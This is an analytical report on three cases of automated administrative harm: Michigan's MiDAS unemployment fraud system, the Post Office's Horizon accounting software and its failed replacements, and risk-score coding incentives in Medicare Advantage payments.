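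So the agency stopped about four months after the first major lawsuit, much sooner than the Australian government stopped averaging under Robodebt. But it left the old findings in force and kept collecting on them. In 2016, under pressure from Congressman Sander Levin, it reviewed the cases the software had decided alone. In January 2017 it extended the review to cases in which staff had played some part, and it finished that August. In July 2017 the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

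A February 2017 settlement of the federal lawsuit made the reforms binding. The agency promised to stop income spreading and to give people proper notice and a chance to respond before it collected money. The day after the settlement, it took $196.36 from the pay of Jason Doss, a Ford worker. By then it had taken more than $14,000 from him and was demanding nearly $70,000 more. The deduction may have been allowed, since a January court order had given the state 45 days to suspend collection.

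The agency kept collecting from others for much longer. In March 2020 the director of Gray's former clinic told state senators that the agency was probably still pursuing close to 20,000 of the people MiDAS had charged. Kohl reports that the agency was still garnishing some people's wages in 2024. The agency upheld about 18,800 findings in its review, which is close to the clinic's estimate. The clinic and the agency may therefore disagree mainly about whether those findings were correct, and the 30-day limit prevents many of the accused from contesting them.

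The legislature cut the penalty from 400 to 100 percent in 2017, which reduced the bill in the earlier example from $50,000 to $20,000 before interest. It also delayed the start of interest on overpayments, banned interest where the agency had made the error, and sent part of some penalties to other funds.

### The Bauserman case

Bauserman sued in state court on 9 September 2015, shortly after the automatic findings ended. He argued that the agency had taken people's property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond. The agency argued that the claims came too late and that the state constitution gave no right to damages.

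A state law required people to give notice of such claims within six months. The Court of Appeals ruled in 2017 that the period began when the agency issued its finding, so Bauserman had missed the deadline. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that it began when the agency first took money. This allowed his case to proceed but limited the class to people who had first lost money on or after 9 March 2015, six months before he sued. People who had first lost money earlier were excluded, even if they had never seen a notice from the agency.

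In July 2022 the same court ruled 4 to 3 that people can claim damages when the state violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already exists. The dissenting judges said the majority had gone too far, and two of them argued that only the legislature could create such a right.

Three months later, the state agreed to pay $20 million. According to Bridge Michigan, a judge gave final approval in January 2024 to the settlement, which covered about 3,200 people and averaged $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer said all of them would receive more than they had lost.

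In Ben-Shahar's model of product recalls, past liability accumulates and makes stopping more expensive. Michigan's six-month deadline complicates the comparison, because many of the oldest claims expired. This made it cheaper for the agency to admit its errors, but it also reduced the liability that might have pushed it to stop. Officials could not rely on either effect in 2015, because the courts had not yet decided when the six months began.

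### Replacing the platform

The automatic fraud findings were one function of a platform that also took claims, paid benefits and collected employers' taxes, and the agency could switch them off and keep everything else. The state still depended on a supplier's platform for the other functions. A stronger dependence of this kind kept Britain's Post Office using Horizon, its discredited branch accounting system.

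In November 2022, the state chose the consulting firm Deloitte to build a successor. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system* (2022) put the cost at more than $78 million over ten years and cited the old system's difficulties during the pandemic. The agency expected the new system, later named MiUI, to be fully working in 2025 and said users should see no interruption.

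Neither forecast proved correct. By October 2025, Palmer was promising a launch in summer 2026 (*Unemployment agency balances legal duty with support for claimants*, 2025). Technical problems then delayed the first stage, for employers, from December 2025 to early 2026, according to NFIB's *New MI Unemployment System Launch Delayed for Early 2026* (2026). The partial launch in February closed the online service for more than four days.

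For the final switch, the agency shut its website accounts, phone lines and local offices from the afternoon of 2 November 2026 until the morning of 9 November while staff moved the records (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon*). Claimants who had missed the last chance to confirm that they were looking for work faced late payments, though they could file for those weeks afterwards. MiUI then replaced the old platform completely. Workers can no longer file a new claim by phone (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*).

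### The vendor's account and the state's

In a TIME magazine interview that Kohl quotes, the company that built MiDAS said the system had worked as the state intended. The company said officials asked for the fraud feature to stop only once the feature had become a big enough story in the newspapers.

The state has described the episode as a failure of supervision. Officials told WDET that a computer program and a lack of human oversight had caused the problems (*Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud*, 2017). Wanda Stokes, whose department oversaw the agency from 2016, said the harm to workers should not have happened. Attorney General Dana Nessel called it an "error" when she announced the settlement in 2022.

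The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. According to the summary of the federal appeals ruling, the agency wanted the software to decide as many parts of a claim as possible and programmed the rules that turned an unanswered questionnaire into a fraud finding. This supports the vendor's account of the design, but it doesn't show that anyone at the agency wanted false findings. The appeals court ruled in favour of the agency's supervisors because the plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law.

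The vendor also had reasons to blame its customer, since it was selling similar systems to other states and admitting a defect could have harmed that business. Undark found that nobody involved in building or approving MiDAS had accepted responsibility in the court documents then available.

### Whether penalty income caused the delay

Kohl calls the Michigan case "stategraft", a term for a state unlawfully taking residents' property for its own benefit. The term fits the result, because the agency took money it had no right to and the state held some of it for years. That result doesn't show whether the money made officials slow to act.

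Penalty income probably did little to delay the suspension. While the automatic findings were running, the state spent only about $1.1 million a year from the penalty account and let the balance climb past $100 million. The legislature showed some interest in the money in 2014–15, when it raised the amount available for spending from $5.4 million to $23.4 million, but the state spent almost none of the increase. Training programmes did not begin to rely on the money until the budget that started in October 2015, after the findings had stopped.

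When the state stopped making new fraud findings, it lost little income at first because it could still collect on the old ones. The account's revenue peaked at $61 million in the year after the suspension. The early suspension therefore doesn't prove that the income was unimportant.

Staff cuts may also explain why errors persisted for the first 22 months. With a third fewer employees, the agency had few people to check findings or answer the phone, so complaints did not reach anyone who could act on them. The money saved on staff was also a kind of profit from automation, but the cuts would have made the agency slow to notice errors even if the penalties had brought in no money.

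The money may have had more influence on the refunds. By September 2016 the account held more than seven times what the state eventually paid back, so a shortage of funds cannot explain the wait. The law that moved $10 million of the penalties into the general fund took effect on 9 January 2017, three days after the agency announced that it would review the remaining cases and before anyone knew how much the state owed back.

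Yet later that year the same legislature cut the penalty to a quarter of its former size, although this would reduce the account's revenue. Legislators determined to protect that income would probably not have made the cut. They gave up some future penalty income but kept spending the existing balance, which is easier to defend politically because the loss falls on later budgets.

The state probably defended the Bauserman case for so long because the question of damages affected every future claim that the state had violated someone's constitutional rights. It would have had reason to fight even if the penalty account had been empty. The penalty income explains least about the replacement of the platform, which came nine years after the penalty cut and followed the pandemic's strain on the system.

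The agency's files may contain direct evidence of motive. Lawyers in the class actions expected to examine more than a million documents, including internal emails, but the settlement came before any trial on what officials had known and why they had waited.

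## Horizon: a discredited system the Post Office could not leave

Horizon is the accounting and till software that British post offices have used since about 2000. Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, supplies it to the Post Office, which the government owns. For years the Post Office treated Horizon's figures as proof that the people running its branches owed it money. According to the BBC's *Post Office paid £600m to continue using Horizon*, the Post Office prosecuted about 700 of them for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. The prosecutions then stopped, but branches still use Horizon, 14 years after the Post Office began looking for another supplier. Michigan also took eleven years to replace MiDAS after it ended the automatic fraud findings, but the Post Office's several expensive attempts to replace Horizon failed.

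### How a software error became a branch manager's debt

Self-employed managers, known as subpostmasters, run most post offices. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained* recounts that in 1999 the government began connecting about 14,000 branches to Horizon, which replaced their paper accounts. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold, and the subpostmaster regularly counted what was there. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall.

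One bug came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington, in Scotland, and the High Court later examined it:

1. A clerk recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash at a small outreach counter.
2. The screen did not close when the clerk pressed Enter, so the clerk pressed the key again.
3. Horizon recorded another £8,000 delivery each time, making four in all.
4. The accounts now showed that £32,000 had arrived, but the counter had received only £8,000.
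5. Horizon therefore showed a shortfall of £24,000.

The standard contract made managers liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, and for any losses their assistants caused. In practice, the Post Office held them liable for any shortfall Horizon showed. A manager had to pay in the missing sum or accept it as a debt before the branch could start its next accounting period. Managers who could not explain a shortfall usually had to pay it until 2019, when the High Court ruled that the burden of proof lay with the Post Office.

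When a manager pays for a loss that never happened, the Post Office ends up with a real surplus. Second Sight, the forensic accountants the Post Office had hired to review Horizon, reported in 2015 that unexplained surpluses passed into the Post Office's profits after about three years. Some of the managers' money probably became profit in this way, though the amount remains unclear.

Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. In its *Introduction*, he found that a number of employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could show losses that were "illusory rather than real". The Post Office still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" for almost all of that version's life, which ended in 2010.

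The Post Office could at any time have stopped treating Horizon's balances as proof, without new software. Replacing Horizon was much harder, because branches also depended on it for banking, government services, post and ordinary sales.

### Who owned the code

Lock-in is dependence on a supplier or system that, in the short run, costs more to leave than to keep. The Post Office's lock-in began in July 1999, when it signed a £548 million contract under pressure from the government. The contract did not give the Post Office ownership of Horizon's core code.

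In May 1999 the Treasury told the prime minister, Tony Blair, that Fujitsu's subsidiary ICL would not grant permanent licences for all the intellectual property. It warned that a third party might turn out to own the rights and could then "drive a costly settlement with the Post Office". The Post Office ended up having to deal with Fujitsu itself as the owner. A spokesperson for Blair told the BBC that Blair had taken the concerns seriously, and that the government went ahead after an independent panel judged the project viable.

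The contract did not give the Post Office the code, so it could not inspect the part of Horizon that processed transactions. It relied on Fujitsu's assurances that this part worked and prosecuted managers on the basis of them. Not having the code therefore weakened both its evidence against managers and its position in any negotiation to leave Horizon.

In 2010 the Post Office moved to a new version, Horizon Online, which Fujitsu also developed and supplied. Mike Young, the Post Office's chief operations officer until April 2012, told the inquiry that Fujitsu's managers had said the Post Office paid for the service but Fujitsu owned the code.

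### Three failed attempts to leave

The Post Office began looking for a new supplier in 2012. By July 2013 its board papers listed the risk that Fujitsu would not license its code on reasonable terms. The Post Office chose IBM to build a replacement, but the project collapsed in 2016 at a cost of £40 million. It then extended Fujitsu's contract by at least four years for £107 million. Ian Makgill, a procurement specialist, told the BBC that without Fujitsu's code IBM would have had to start from scratch, at a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. He thought this had contributed to the collapse.

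The second attempt was to move Horizon from Fujitsu's Belfast data centres to Amazon's cloud service. In 2021 the Post Office bought up to two more years of Fujitsu's other services from April 2023, but planned to let the data centre contract expire in March 2023. *IT services* (2021), the Post Office's public notice of the change, also mentions a new process for accessing some of Fujitsu's intellectual property.

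The cloud move failed because Horizon's old, tightly connected design created technical problems that the Post Office could not afford to solve, according to its *Extension of Horizon Data Centre Operations and Central Network Services* (2023). Saf Ismail, a subpostmaster on the Post Office's board, told the inquiry that the company had spent £35 million and gained only a new air-conditioning system, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal*. The Post Office went back to Fujitsu's data centres. In November 2023 it agreed to spend about £36 million on another year there, including repairs and new equipment, according to its *Extension of the Data Centre Operations and Central Network Services*. It hoped to leave those buildings 16 months later.

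New Branch IT, or NBIT, was the third attempt to replace Horizon. The Post Office announced in May 2022 that it would develop the system largely in-house and switch to it in 2025. The budget rose from £180 million to £1.1 billion, and the expected delay reached as much as five years. Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued?* reports that government project reviewers rated the project "currently unachievable" in 2024.

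A second review that year, by the consultancy Public Digital, traced much of the trouble to the project's aim. Managers had set out to reproduce Horizon on new technology, when they also needed to change how the whole business worked. Developers had tested the software mainly for the branches the Post Office ran itself, although subpostmasters ran most of the network. The team that studied users' needs had shrunk from about 20 specialists to four. The reviewers also found widespread faults in the code and questioned why the company was writing its own till software when it could buy some.

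Senior managers may have hidden the rising cost. Henry Staunton, then the chairman, testified that the board learned how far the budget had grown only after he received an anonymous letter in June 2023. He did not believe that a project could go from over £300 million to over £800 million without someone deliberately withholding the information. Chris Brocklesby, who led the company's transformation, told the board in July 2024 that the government reviewers who had criticised the project were not experts in building systems, and that their worst rating reflected the company's profile and the project's complexity.

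The Post Office abandoned NBIT in 2025. Most of the problems the reviewers found were in the Post Office's own management, skills and software, so Fujitsu's ownership of the Horizon code explains little of this failure. The Post Office had also bought a licence to Horizon-related code in 2023 for £10 million, though it has not said whether the licence covers the part that processes transactions.

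### Bridging contracts

The Post Office's latest extension of its Horizon agreement costs £41 million and runs from April 2026 to March 2027. In its *Freedom of Information Request* (2025) response, the Post Office called this a bridging contract, which is a short extension of an existing agreement while the buyer prepares a replacement. It had already agreed a £63 million extension for the year before, which it blamed on delays to NBIT in *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (March 2025).

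| Agreed | Period covered | £ million | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | At least four years | 107 | Horizon services after the IBM project failed |
| April 2021 | Up to two years from April 2023 | 42.5 | Main services, without the data centres |
| April 2023 | April 2023 to March 2024 | 16.5 | Data centres and network |
| November 2023 | April 2024 to March 2025 | 36 | Data centres and network, with repairs |
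| November 2024 | April 2025 to March 2026 | 63 | All services, with £21 million of upgrades |
| November 2025 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 41 | All services, with £3 million of upgrades |

The five agreements since 2021 total £199 million. The BBC, working with the data firm Tussell, counts more than £600 million in extensions and bridging contracts since 2012.

A one-year extension is too short to build a replacement. According to the Post Office, the delays to NBIT became apparent in October 2023, when it was already too late to have any other system ready by March 2025, 17 months later. Unless another project was already well advanced, the Post Office had to extend the contract or close its branches each time the contract was about to end.

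Procurement law did not stop this from recurring. Public bodies in Britain normally have to invite competing bids for work on this scale, but the Post Office relied on an exception. It applies when economic or technical obstacles prevent a change of contractor and a change would cause serious inconvenience or duplicate costs. A buyer that depends heavily on its supplier can meet that test more easily.

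The exception also limits the price increase to half the value of the original contract. The Post Office applied that limit to each extension separately. In its November notice, also titled *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), it calculated that £41 million was about 4.8 percent of the original value, which it gave as £846.7 million, a higher figure than the BBC's. According to the same notice, the contract's total value had reached £2.479 billion, almost three times the original.

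The £63 million extension also ended Fujitsu's duty to support prosecutions and litigation. The Post Office had stopped prosecuting managers nine years earlier, but the duty had stayed in the contract.

The Post Office wrote in November 2025 that it might need another 6 to 12 months after the latest extension ends in March 2027. NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* lists a report in The Mirror, dated 10 November 2026, that Fujitsu was in line for another £24.8 million of public money. That would pay for about seven months of Horizon at the current annual price, but the money could be for different work.

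### The two replacement contracts

In May 2025 the Post Office invited bids for two contracts. TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* puts their combined value at £492 million. The first supplier would take over Horizon from Fujitsu and later move its supporting systems to the cloud. The second would provide ready-made till software for the branches.

| | Running and modernising Horizon | New till software |
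|---|---|---|
| Estimated value | £322.8 million | £169.2 million |
| Supplier | Accenture | OneView Commerce |
| Contract signed | By mid-June 2026 | Summer 2026, no earlier than 30 July |
| Position when signed | Planning the handover | Planning a phased introduction |

The Post Office announced both winners in May 2026 and expected to sign in early June (*Horizon Replacement Programme*). It signed with Accenture roughly on time. The OneView contract took longer because the Post Office repeatedly extended the standstill period, a compulsory pause between choosing a supplier and signing. On 26 June it withdrew its original assessments of the bids and issued new ones, but OneView won again, according to Stotles' *Horizon Replacement Services*. The Post Office then extended the standstill period twice more.

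When the OneView contract was finally in place, the Post Office also hired Escher, whose software will let it set up new branch transactions quickly. In *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*, the Post Office said it was still working out the timetable and gave no date for the last branch to stop using Horizon.

The Post Office could therefore part with Fujitsu while its branches still use Fujitsu's Horizon software. Accenture is due to operate Horizon while it and OneView build the replacement. TechMarketView's *Post Office issues procurement notice for Horizon services* (2025) reports that the contract now held by Accenture would run until 2031, with a possible extension to 2033.

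The Post Office had justified the latest extension by arguing that it could not simply hand Horizon to another supplier. It can now plan a handover to Accenture mainly because there is more time. Accenture plans to take over knowledge, working methods and key people from Fujitsu, which it could not have done before the contract expired in March 2026. But the plan depends on those people and their knowledge transferring successfully, and the Post Office had repeatedly given the risk of losing that know-how as a reason to keep Fujitsu.

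The Post Office may also be developing a new dependence. Early in 2026 it gave Accenture a separate £54 million contract to run its back-office systems without inviting other bids, according to The Stack's *Accenture wins competition-free £54m from Post Office*. The Post Office justified this by saying that "only Accenture could do this work" while keeping the services running safely enough for another supplier to take them over later. It described the award as temporary, to give it time to prepare a competition. The ready-made till software should reduce one risk, since OneView has to maintain it and adapt it as little as possible to the Post Office's needs.

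### Vendor income and operational dependence

Fujitsu had good commercial reasons to protect its position. The Post Office has spent about £2.5 billion on Fujitsu contracts since 1999, and Makgill told the BBC that the company fought throughout to protect its investment and intellectual property. The £2.5 billion is revenue, not profit, and averages about £90 million a year, more than twice the current price. The contract was therefore worth much less to Fujitsu by 2026 than it had been earlier.

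By the end, Fujitsu did not seem eager to keep the work. In 2024 the Post Office asked for a five-year extension that could have brought Fujitsu up to £180 million. Computer Weekly reported that Fujitsu would continue only if the Post Office convinced it that there was a workable plan to replace Horizon. The contract was extended by one year. Fujitsu may have been worried about its reputation, or it may have been bargaining, but if it had mainly wanted to prolong the fees, it would have had little reason to hesitate.

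The Post Office had much more to lose from a sudden break than Fujitsu did. Fujitsu would lose £41 million a year in revenue, but none of the Post Office's more than 11,500 branches could trade normally for even a day without Horizon. In 2025 a government minister, Baroness Jones, told the House of Lords that removing Fujitsu immediately would mean shutting every local post office. This imbalance gave Fujitsu bargaining power even when it was not trying to keep the contract.

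Ownership of the code was probably a major obstacle until the IBM project failed, but it is a weaker explanation for the ten years since. The 2023 licence cost about a quarter of the current annual fee, yet the Post Office stayed on Horizon because it had no replacement ready. Even if the licence excluded the core code, the kind of new system the Post Office is now buying would not need to copy that code. The failures of the cloud move and NBIT suggest that Horizon's design and the Post Office's own weaknesses made the system hard to replace.

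The money that managers wrongly paid explains even less about why the Post Office failed to replace Horizon. The Post Office was already looking for a new supplier in 2012, while it was still prosecuting managers and defending the system. It could present a change of supplier as modernisation and so avoid the extra claims that follow an admission of error in Ben-Shahar's model.

The Post Office agreed in December 2019 to pay £57.75 million to settle a group lawsuit by managers. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that Parliament overturned the remaining convictions in 2024, and that by October 2026 managers had received more than £1.7 billion in redress under several schemes, with 87 percent of claims settled. This later total covers many more people than the lawsuit did, and equals more than two thirds of the amount the Post Office has agreed to pay Fujitsu since 1999.

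Fujitsu has promised to contribute to the redress. In June 2026 a committee of MPs urged it to make an interim payment immediately, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. Fujitsu had also said it would not bid for government work until the inquiry reported, except with existing customers, according to Computer Weekly. It told the BBC it was focused on helping the Post Office move to a new arrangement while keeping branches open.

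The Post Office has apologised to the victims and says it wants to leave Fujitsu and Horizon as soon as possible. It declined to tell the BBC whether ownership of the code had kept it from leaving, because the inquiry had not finished. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), published on 8 July, Williams wrote that the remaining five volumes of his report were still some months away. They will cover the system's history from its origins to 2026.

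Managers still have trouble with the current version of Horizon. In a 2024 survey of 1,015 managers for the inquiry, seven in ten said they had seen an unexplained discrepancy since January 2020. The survey could not show how many discrepancies came from software errors rather than from mistakes or theft in the branch. The Post Office says it is working with Fujitsu to correct discrepancies and does not intend to prosecute anyone over Horizon's figures again.

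## Medicare Advantage: a payment formula that insurers learned to exploit

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed sum for each member, and the insurer covers the care. Software adjusts that sum using a risk score, which is higher for members with more illnesses on their records. Insurers can therefore increase their income by recording more illnesses.

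Unlike Michigan, which made money from its penalties, the US government loses money from this flaw. The insurers pass part of their gain on to members as extra benefits.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, runs Medicare Advantage. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, reviews the programme every year. According to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), 34.9 million people, 55 percent of those eligible, were enrolled in Medicare Advantage plans in 2025. The government will pay insurers about $615 billion in 2026, some $76 billion more than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare.

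### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

CMS multiplies a base rate by the member's risk score. The calculation works like this:

1. CMS sets a maximum rate for each county, called the benchmark, at 95 to 115 percent of what traditional Medicare spends per person there. Plans with high quality ratings get a higher benchmark.
2. The insurer bids the amount it expects to spend on a member of average health.
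3. Nearly all insurers bid below the benchmark. They receive their bid plus a rebate, usually 65 or 70 percent of the difference, which they must use for extra benefits and related overheads and profit.
4. The software adds up points for the member's age, sex and other characteristics, and for conditions diagnosed in the previous year. A score of 1 represents average expected costs.

A diagnosis counts only if the medical record supports it and it comes from a hospital stay or a consultation with a clinician. The insurer doesn't have to show that anyone treated the condition.

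KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), a brief by a health policy research organisation, gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure whose plan has a base rate of $12,000. The insurer searches his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity. CMS calculates his final risk score by dividing the raw score by 1.067, which keeps the national average at 1, and then subtracting 5.9 percent because insurers record more diagnoses.

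| | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Raw risk score | 1.034 | 1.220 |
| Final risk score | 0.912 | 1.076 |
| Payment for the year | $10,943 | $12,911 |

The added diagnosis is worth $1,968 a year, an increase of 18 percent, even if the man's care stays exactly the same.

Insurers can be overpaid even when the diagnosis is accurate, because CMS calculates points from the records of traditional Medicare, where doctors are usually paid for procedures and have little reason to list every illness. When they omit an illness, the model attributes its cost to the conditions they did list, so those conditions get too many points. An insurer that records everything collects these inflated points, plus points for the illnesses that doctors in traditional Medicare leave out.

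Recording more illnesses also helps an insurer attract members. MedPAC compares three imaginary plans that cover the same people at the same cost. A plan with a risk score of 0.97 can offer $15 of extra benefits a month. A second plan of the same quality records more diagnoses, which raises its score to 1.03 and lets it offer $52. The third has a score of 0.97 and the top quality rating, but can offer only $49. An insurer that refuses to search for diagnoses may therefore lose members to one that does. MedPAC commissioner Scott Sarran said the system "creates irresistible incentives to play the game", according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Persist*.

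### How insurers find more diagnoses

Insurers look for missing diagnoses in data they already hold. A prescription for insulin, for example, suggests diabetes. Staff can then check the patient's notes, which is called chart review. Some insurers and their contractors use artificial intelligence to pick the charts most likely to bring in money. In 2022, chart reviews produced 9 million payable conditions that appeared in no other record of a visit that year. These added about $24 billion to payments in 2023. Several lawsuits allege that insurers used the reviews to add diagnoses without checking whether the ones they had already submitted were correct.

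Insurers also collect diagnoses through health risk assessments, in which a clinician asks about the member's health at an annual check-up or during a home visit that the insurer arranges. Conditions found only in these assessments brought insurers about $15 billion in 2023. About 80 percent of that money came from check-ups, although home visits attract much of the criticism. MedPAC attributes roughly half of insurers' extra recording of diagnoses to chart reviews and assessments combined.

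Insurers also pay doctors to confirm suspected diagnoses, and some own the doctors' practices. MedPAC cites a working paper by Meyers and colleagues on primary care doctors who joined corporate practices. The risk scores of these doctors' Medicare Advantage patients rose by 25 percent within two years and 35 percent within five, but the patients used no more care.

Some of the added diagnoses are wrong. Federal inspectors examined diagnoses of types they considered especially error-prone and found that medical records did not support 70 percent of the diagnoses. For one group of acute stroke diagnoses, the error rate was 96 percent, usually because the patient had suffered the stroke in the past. Because of how the inspectors chose their cases, these rates don't apply to diagnoses in general.

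### MedPAC's estimate and the insurers' objections

Less than a third of the $76 billion comes from coding intensity, the extent to which insurers record more diagnoses than doctors in traditional Medicare would for the same people. Most of the rest comes from favourable selection, which means that people who join private plans tend to cost less than their risk scores predict.

| Part of the 2026 estimate | Compared with traditional Medicare | $ billion |
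|---|---|---|
| Payments before selection and coding | −1% | −3 |
| Favourable selection | +11% | +57 |
| Coding intensity, after the 5.9 percent cut | +4% | +22 |
| Total | +14% | +76 |

MedPAC estimates selection by comparing what people cost in traditional Medicare before switching to a private plan with what their scores predicted. It then allows for changes after the switch and extends the result to other members. It found that the 2023 membership would have cost 9 percent less than predicted. Insurers may encourage selection through the benefits they design, but it can also happen because people who dislike using medical care prefer private plans.

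To estimate coding intensity, MedPAC compares groups with the same mix of age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and residence in an institution. It assumes that these groups are equally ill and attributes any remaining difference in scores to how diagnoses are recorded. By this method, it estimates that insurers' scores in 2026 are about 10 percent too high before the 5.9 percent cut and about 4 percent too high after it.

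That assumption is the method's main weakness, and MedPAC (2026) lists it among the method's limits. If private plans attract sicker people than their age and circumstances suggest, MedPAC will mistake real illness for heavy recording. But Oseran and colleagues, whose study MedPAC cites, used laboratory data and found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans. Another study found that insurers reported obesity 96 percent more often, and moderate kidney disease 56 percent more often, than traditional Medicare did. Diabetes was more common in the private plans, so some of the recorded difference is real.

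AHIP, the insurers' trade association, made a different objection in *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025). CMS is allowed to cut risk scores by more than 5.9 percent, and AHIP argued that by choosing not to, CMS had in effect rejected MedPAC's figures. This is weak evidence, because an agency can decline to make an unpopular cut for reasons unrelated to the estimate.

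A year later the industry had a stronger argument. In *Before You Read MedPAC's March Report* (Buck, 2026), the Better Medicare Alliance, an industry group, cited a new analysis by CMS's own leaders, who estimated that excess coding in 2022 would have been only 1.5 to 2 percent, far below the usual figure of 10 percent. KFF explains that the low figure assumes CMS was already using a revised risk model, which it did not fully adopt until 2026. Since coding tends to grow, 2 percent in 2022 is compatible with MedPAC's figure of 4 percent in 2026.

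Insurers also complain, in an industry statement in Becker's Payer Issues' *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service*, that MedPAC's estimates do not "even attempt to capture the superior value of the program". The value of the plans matters when judging whether the extra spending is worthwhile, but it doesn't change the amount.

MedPAC's forecasts have nevertheless been too high. In 2025 MedPAC put that year's coding intensity at 16 percent before the cut. It lowered that estimate to 12 percent in 2026, after new data showed that the revised model worked better than expected and that coding was growing more slowly.

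### Three kinds of repair

Congress has required CMS to reduce insurers' risk scores since 2010. The reduction began at 3.41 percent and reached 5.9 percent in 2018, which has been the legal minimum since. MedPAC estimates that CMS would have needed to reduce scores by 9.3 percent in 2026 to cancel the effect of coding.

A larger flat cut would be unfair, however, because insurers differ widely in how many extra diagnoses they record. In 2024 about half of them, with 16 percent of members, recorded so few that the existing cut took away more than they had gained. Eight insurers recorded over 20 percent more than traditional Medicare and kept most of the benefit. In 2016 MedPAC recommended excluding diagnoses found only in health risk assessments, using two years of records for everyone, and then adjusting for whatever difference remained. Ten years later the recommendation has still not been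 adopted.

The revised risk model, V28, was more effective. In it, CMS removed or limited the conditions that insurers recorded most aggressively. Under the old model, for example, adding vascular disease to the record of an 80-year-old man with diabetes raised the yearly payment from $8,010 to $11,630. V28 greatly narrowed that category. CMS phased the model in by thirds from 2024 to 2026, and KFF reports that the excess left after the flat cut fell from 10 percent in 2023 to about 4 percent.

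V28 generally reduced scores most for the insurers that had recorded the most diagnoses, but its effects were uneven. Three insurers with coding intensity between 14.5 and 14.9 percent under the old model fell to 0.5, 8.6 and 11.8 percent under V28. HMP Global Learning Network reported that several MedPAC commissioners called V28 a blunt tool that also hurts smaller or more compliant companies.

Audits are the only fix meant to recover money already paid for diagnoses that the medical record does not support. They have recovered little. For 2007, auditors examined 201 members from each of 37 contracts, and CMS collected $13.7 million. It then audited nothing for the next three years. MedPAC estimates that coding intensity raised payments by $184 billion between 2007 and 2024. The two sums are not directly comparable, because accurate diagnoses can also add to coding intensity, and audits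 do not recover payments for them.

Recoveries were small partly because CMS reclaimed money only for the members in its sample. Suppose auditors find overpayments averaging $1,000 among 201 members who represent 20,000 others. CMS would recover about $200,000 from the sample, but about $20 million if it applied that average to everyone the sample represents. A rule issued in 2023 allowed this wider recovery for payments from 2018 onwards.

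The insurer Humana sued over the 2023 rule, which dropped CMS's earlier plan to reduce each recovery to allow for looser record-keeping in traditional Medicare. In September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule because CMS had changed its reasons between the proposal and the final version and had not properly discussed the costs with insurers that had relied on the earlier policy. CMS appealed, and in March 2026 MedPAC described the amount CMS could recover as uncertain. CMS had meanwhile promised to audit every contract and had selected 355 for the 2019 payment year.

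### How CMS softened the 2027 rules

In April 2025 CMS set the terms for 2026. It completed the move to V28, kept the flat cut at the minimum and raised payments to insurers by 5.06 percent. Its proposal for 2027, published in January 2026, would have raised payments by only 0.09 percent. CMS planned to recalculate the risk model with newer data and ignore diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, which insurers submit without connecting them to a particular visit.

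Investors reacted immediately. Humana's shares opened about 20 percent lower, according to Mondaq's *Medicare Advantage at an Inflection Point*, and several competitors' shares fell 10 to 13 percent. Shares in UnitedHealth, the programme's largest insurer, fell almost as much as Humana's, but the company had also issued a weaker profit forecast.

In reports that AHIP commissioned and sent to CMS, the consultancy Wakely warned that plans without a premium might have to halve their extra benefits and that older people could face another $1,000 in costs, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Benefits coverage for no-premium Medicare Advantage plans could drop 50%*. CMS received a record of almost 47,000 comments on the proposal, according to the same outlet's *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*.

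CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) set the final terms in April. CMS dropped the recalculated model and raised payments by 2.48 percent, or more than $13 billion. The increase is 4.98 percent with expected growth in risk scores included.

| Change between the proposal and the final terms | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Dropping the recalculated model | +2.20 |
| Newer data on the growth of medical costs | +0.36 |
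| Updated local prices | −0.17 |
| Total | +2.39 |

Dropping the new model therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference, and was worth roughly $12 billion to insurers in one year. CMS said the market needed more time to adjust to V28, and its Medicare director, Klomp, gave the same explanation in *‘The days of unlimited increases in rate must end’* (Becker's Payer Issues). CMS justified the decision by the strain on the industry and did not argue that the older data, from 2018 and 2019, were more accurate, though this doesn't prove that lobbying changed the decision. HFMA, an association of healthcare finance professionals, says the recalculation could return in 2028 or later.

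CMS kept the ban on unlinked chart reviews but made an exception for people who change insurer, which reduced the expected saving from 1.78 to 1.53 percent of payments. Insurers may also get around the ban, since they can keep a diagnosis by linking it to a visit. Unlinked reviews supplied only a third of the diagnoses added through chart review in 2022. The economist Fiedler (2026) notes that unlinked reviews had raised scores by about 1.8 percent in 2021, so CMS seems to assume that insurers will win back very little.

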